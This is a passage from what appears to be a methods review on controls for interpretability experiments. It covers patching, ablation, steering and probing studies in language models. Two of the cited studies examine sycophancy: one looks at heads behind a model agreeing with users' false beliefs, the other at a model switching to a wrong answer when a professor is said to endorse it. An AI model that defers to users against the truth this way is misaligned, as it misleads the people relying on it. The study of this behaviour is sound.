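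The edit at all later layers selected the correct answer on all 64 test prompts in both models. This score is not evidence of where the task is represented, because any patch that includes the last token's residual stream after the final layer reproduces the donor prompt's prediction. The edit at one layer had almost no effect, possibly because later layers still read the shuffled examples from earlier tokens. This result shows that the last token's activation at that layer was not sufficient, but the task could still be represented elsewhere.

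Ablations that remove a direction at every layer need a control that also edits every layer. One option is to remove a rejected candidate, which is a direction that was computed from the same prompts as the chosen one but had no effect on the behaviour when tested alone. If the behaviour survives this control, the number of edited layers cannot by itself explain why removing the chosen direction abolished it. The two directions should also carry similar shares of the activations' variance. If the rejected direction carries less, removing it is a smaller change, and the control has the same weakness as a random direction.

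### Edits that only supply an answer

An edit can also work by pushing the output towards one answer, without changing the information the site is supposed to hold. Experimenters can test for this by keeping the edit fixed and changing something else that should affect the answer.

Shih and colleagues trained a model to track a hidden bit through a sequence of moves and write down the state after each move. At one written state, they flipped the bit in the residual stream without changing the text. If the edit changes the model's record of the state, the model should apply the next move to the flipped bit. It did so in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same dimension.

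They then changed the next move while keeping the edited state. The prediction matched the result of the actual move more often than the result of the other move, by 57 and 68 percentage points under the two sets of rules. If the edit had simply favoured one answer, the prediction would not have followed the move. They also inserted an activation from a real run in which a different move had followed. Under the first set of rules, the model's prediction followed the current move 80% of the time and the move from the other run 20% of the time.

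A function vector for the first set of rules produced the intended next state in 64% of held-out cases, not far below the 80% for the direct edit. But at most 13.4% of its squared length lay in the subspace where the researchers had found the bit, so it changed the activation mostly in other directions. Its success is therefore poor evidence that it writes to that subspace, although later layers might convert the vector into the same information.

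In patching experiments, the choice of donor (the run that supplies the activations) can help distinguish activations that carry a rule from those that carry a particular answer. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) studied models that complete patterns of arbitrary words. Under the ABA rule, the third word repeats the first, and under the ABB rule, it repeats the second. Wessel patched head activations from a prompt with ten examples into a prompt with one example or none.

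With no examples, Gemma 2-2B followed the ABA rule 1% of the time. Patching 16 selected heads from an ABA donor raised the rate to 56%, while patching random heads outside the circuit gave a rate below 1%. Given the same unfinished pattern, the model produced the first word when the donor followed ABA and the second word when the donor followed ABB, so the difference came from the donor and not from the prompt.

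These donors shared the query's words, so they could have carried the answer. Wessel also used shuffled donors, which followed the same rule but had none of the same words. For the heads thought to carry the rule, shuffled donors worked about as well as matched ones in Llama 3.1-8B, where both raised accuracy on ABA to 83% when the prompt had one example. Shuffled donors achieved 69% of the matched effect in Gemma and 52% in Qwen 3-4B. These heads therefore seem to carry the rule separately from the words in Llama, but partly together with them in the other two models.

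### The same edit in other layers

An edit that works at one layer may work just as well at another. A claim that Henry later withdrew illustrates why the comparison needs to match the number of edited sites and their depth.

A concept's direction changes considerably from layer to layer, often until late in the network. Henry divided each model's layers into regions around the peaks in the concept's separation. The directions at the start and end of a region had an average cosine similarity of only 0.285. Henry proposed removing the concept at the "handoff layer" just after each region, where the direction should have stopped changing.

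Removing concepts at the handoff layers worked better than removing them at the peaks in 341 of 493 combinations of model and concept (69.2%). But a handoff layer is always at least as deep as the corresponding peak, and Henry measured the remaining separation at the final layer. A later ablation leaves the model fewer layers to rebuild the concept, so the advantage could come from depth alone rather than from the direction having settled.

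Henry then compared the handoff layers with control layers meant to have the same depth. The first version of this control removed the direction at a single layer, while the main edit removed it at every handoff layer, an average of 2.57 layers. The control layers were also shallower, on average 36% of the way through the network compared with 64% for the handoff layers, because Henry had matched them only to the first handoff layer. In the corrected version, Henry paired each handoff layer with its own control layer at a similar depth.

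| Control | Combinations where the handoff layers did better | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, matched to the shallowest handoff | 361 of 382 (94.5%) | 41.9 points |
| One layer for each handoff layer, each matched in depth | 263 of 493 (53.3%) | −5.7 points |

A test on the 29 models' win rates gave p = 0.456 for the corrected comparison, and Henry withdrew the claim that handoff layers are much better than other layers of similar depth. The negative average comes mainly from two GPT-2 models in which ablation often increased the separation, so it does not mean that the control layers were better. Without those two models, the handoff layers had an advantage of 1.9 points. Henry also tried eight combinations of excluded models and test statistics, but only one gave p < 0.05, which is too little evidence to establish a smaller advantage.

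The last region always ends at the final layer, so the corrected control could not use a later layer for that region. In 453 of the 493 combinations, at least one control layer came from inside a region. Control layers may also be so close to the handoff layers that they contain nearly the same information, since each layer only adds to the residual stream. The result is therefore evidence against a special role for the handoff layers, but it does not show that distant layers would work equally well.

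Henry also compared the handoff layers with randomly placed windows of layers in 13 models, and the handoff layers did better in 169 of 221 combinations. But the random windows could fall anywhere after the embedding, so depth may again explain part of the advantage.

A control site also needs an edit fitted to it, as the optimised edits at random heads in Alpaca-7B showed. Henry estimated a new direction at every control layer. Reusing the chosen layer's direction would have put the controls at a disadvantage, because concept directions change so much with depth.

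### Heads that write larger outputs

Researchers often select attention heads by the size of their outputs or by how much those outputs differ between two kinds of prompt. Editing the selected heads may then have a large effect merely because they write more to the residual stream than most heads do. Comparing them with the same number of random heads does not rule out this explanation.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, looked for heads involved in sycophantic agreement with a user's false beliefs. Pandey selected the heads whose outputs differed most both between true and false statements and between prompts in which the user was right or wrong. These were compared with two control groups, one matched in number and the other in the norm of the weight matrix through which each head writes to the residual stream. The table shows how much zeroing each group changed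 the logit difference used as the readout.

| Model | Selected heads | Norm-matched heads | Count-matched heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.91 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.64 | −0.01 | −0.15 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8.47 | 2.98 | 0.73 |
| Phi-4 | 0.99 | −0.56 | not given |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.60 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

In Mistral-7B, the selected heads had 45 times the effect of count-matched heads but only 1.5 times the effect of norm-matched heads, which means most of their apparent specificity could come from the size of their weights. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.3-70B, the selected heads had at least six times the effect of norm-matched heads, so weight size alone does not explain the result. The sign of the effect also differs in Qwen3-8B, so the heads probably do not play the same role in every model.

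The control matches heads only by their weights, so it may not support Pandey's conclusion that output size is ruled out as the cause. The selected heads were chosen because their outputs change between the two kinds of prompt, but a control head with large weights may produce almost the same output on both. A stricter control would use heads whose outputs change as much as those of the selected heads, but in response to an unrelated contrast.

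Accuracy on a separate task can help show whether an edit damaged the model generally. Zeroing the selected heads in Gemma-2-2B raised the rate of sycophantic answers from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on true-or-false questions went from 69% to 70%. This suggests that the model became more agreeable without losing the ability to judge statements. The check is less informative for Qwen3-8B, where accuracy was 50% before and after. Guessing would give about that score if half the statements were true, so the model had little measurable ability to lose.

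### Ranking a set against many random sets

One random set of heads is a poor baseline if random sets vary a lot. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, measured this variation in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. Each of 12 scoring methods picked the 100 heads that attended most to the relevant part of an image. For each selection, they drew random sets from the remaining heads, with the same number in each layer as the selection.

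A set's rank among random sets gives a p-value,

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

where R is the number of random sets and b is the number that score at least as high as the selected set. With 20 random sets, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 250, it is 1/251, or about 0.004. The difference matters when researchers test several sets. Under the Holm correction for multiple tests, they multiply the smallest of 12 p-values by 12. With 20 random sets, even a selected set that beats all of them gets a corrected value of about 0.57. With 250, it can reach 0.048.

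Kadir and Sonntag applied two interventions to each set of attention heads. In the steering test, they forced the heads to attend to one part of an image and measured how much more likely the correct answer was when that part was the right one. Individual random sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to 0.84. One selected set scored 0.148, which is far from both extremes but almost equal to the 0.147 average of its 20 random sets. None of the 12 selected sets steered significantly better than its random sets (p was at least 0.14).

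The masking test prevented the heads from attending to the image. Its score was the resulting drop in the probability of the correct answer, minus the drop when the image did not match the question. The random sets clustered near zero. Two selected sets scored 0.116 and 0.126, higher than all 250 of their random sets and 17 to 19 standard deviations above their average. When the text asked to find an object, the heads in both selected sets attended from the words of that request to the object in the image.

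Random sets do not control for everything that distinguishes the selected heads, so the researchers also chose some control sets deliberately. The 100 heads that attend most to images in general scored −0.002. Sets meant to cause general damage, including whole layers and up to 400 random heads, scored at most 0.025. The masking effect therefore does not come from attention to images in general or from disabling many heads.

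Two earlier studies of visual heads, one based on steering and the other on masking, each used a single random set. This may have been adequate for masking, since random sets hardly varied, but it was close to uninformative for steering. The steering result also depends on the strength of the intervention, which raised or lowered attention scores by 10,000 and so almost entirely determined where a head attended. In a pilot with weaker steering, the effects of several selected sets seemed to differ from those of random sets, so the null result may partly reflect saturation.

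### Sites that looked best in a scan

Experimenters who test many sites and report the best one can get an impressive result from noise. Suppose a scan covers 144 sites (6 layers by 24 token positions) and none has any effect. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest estimate will average about 2.6 standard errors above zero. Treated as the only test, an estimate that large has a one-sided p-value of about 0.005. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing the site on one set of examples and testing it on another.

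Li and colleagues ran a scan of this size to find where in a model a false appeal to authority changes its answer. They told DeepSeek-14B that a Stanford professor thought a wrong option was correct. In 48 cases, the model switched from the right answer to the professor's. They patched activations from the run without the hint into the run with it and measured how much of the margin between the two answers this restored. If a site carries the hint's influence, patching it should restore more of the margin in these cases than in matched questions where the hint did not change the answer.

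The scan, which used 33 changed cases and 33 controls, found sites where the changed cases recovered more than the controls. But when the researchers patched the selected sites together, the controls recovered more. The controls also recovered more in a held-out test, where the researchers selected sites on some of the changed cases and evaluated them on others. Four further tests did not find greater recovery in the changed cases. In one of these, the researchers chose candidate layers on separate cases but still picked the best layer and position within each test case, which brings back part of the selection problem.

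These negative results are weaker than they look because the researchers scored patches by normalised recovery, the fraction of the hint's drop in margin that a patch reverses, clipped to between 0 and 1. Suppose the hint lowers the margin from 3 to −2 in a changed case, and a patch raises it to 0.5, for a recovery of 2.5/5 = 0.5. In a control, the hint might lower the margin only from 3 to 2.8. A patch that raises it to 3.1 then gives 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, which is clipped to 1. The control appears to recover twice as well, although the patch moved its margin far less. The study therefore did not rule out a site, although it failed to confirm one.

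A similar drop occurred in *When Skills Fail to Compose*, which examines why two learned skills that work separately often fail in the same prompt. The researchers transplanted activations from runs in which a skill worked into runs in which the combination failed. When they chose a site separately for each case, the transplant raised accuracy by at least 10 percentage points in 19 of 30 cases. In 18 of these, it also beat a transplant from a run with the wrong skill, so the content of the activation mattered. But when they fixed one site for each model, the transplant beat every control in only 7 of 39 cases.

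The two counts are not directly comparable because the researchers scored the fixed sites by the logits of the first digit, not by the accuracy of the full answer. They also ran wider searches in a seven-billion-parameter model and set in advance how many successes would count as a positive result. Single sites succeeded in one of eight cases, short of the required four, and bands of layers succeeded in one of five, short of the required three. The transplants thus often helped at a site chosen for the particular case, but the study found no shared site that would explain the failures.

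### Checking that the ablation removed the information

If an ablation leaves a behaviour intact, the model may not depend on the site, or the ablation may not have removed the relevant information. Experimenters can distinguish these possibilities by fitting a new probe to the ablated activations. Reusing the old probe is not enough, because it can fail even when the information remains. Suppose activations for two classes are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the old probe reads only the first coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero makes the old probe useless, but a new probe can still separate the classes by reading the second.

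Henry reports a test of this kind from a companion paper. Removing a concept direction from GPT-2 lowered the AUROC of a probe on held-out sentences from 0.995 to 0.64, so the ablation had removed much of the information. In Gemma-2-2B, the AUROC barely changed, from 0.948 to 0.95. The estimated direction was unstable in Gemma, where directions fitted on two halves of the data had a cosine of only 0.62 to 0.90, compared with at least 0.96 in GPT-2. The difference between the classes was spread over many more dimensions in Gemma, so 250 sentence pairs were too few to estimate one direction well.

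Removing the concept directions from the two Gemma-2 models reduced the separation between class averages by 38.6% on average, and always by more than removing any of the ten random directions did. The information still remained fully decodable, so passing the random-direction control does not show that an ablation has erased it. Henry therefore treats the layer comparisons in these models as uninformative, not as evidence that the choice of layer makes no difference.

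With joint ablations, the experimenter needs to fit a new probe after the last edited site while all the edits are active, and again in later layers, where attention can bring the information back from other tokens. If the probe still scores well, a lack of effect on behaviour is inconclusive, because the model may still be using the information that remains. A score near chance is stronger evidence that the ablation worked, but a linear probe can miss information stored nonlinearly.

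### What each control leaves open

| Control | Rival explanation it excludes | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions at the same site | Removing or adding any direction would work | Other meaningful directions might work |
| Equally long structured directions | Any meaningful push of that size would work | The edit may use a hidden pathway |
| A rejected direction removed at every layer | Editing that many layers is enough | The rejected direction may carry less variance |
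| A changed next step, or a donor with different words | The edit only supplies an answer | The donor may share other properties with the target run |
| The same edit at equally many sites of similar depth | Any late or broad edit would work | Neighbouring layers may hold nearly the same information |
| Norm-matched heads | The chosen heads merely have larger output weights | Their outputs may still change more between prompts |
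| Many layer-matched random sets | Any heads in those layers would work | Some heads in the chosen set may do nothing |
| Sets chosen to cause general damage | Disabling many heads is enough | Other kinds of damage might affect the readout |
| Site selection and testing on separate examples | The site won the scan by chance | The result may not extend to other kinds of prompt |
| A probe fitted again after ablation | A null result means only that the information remained | Later layers may rebuild the information |
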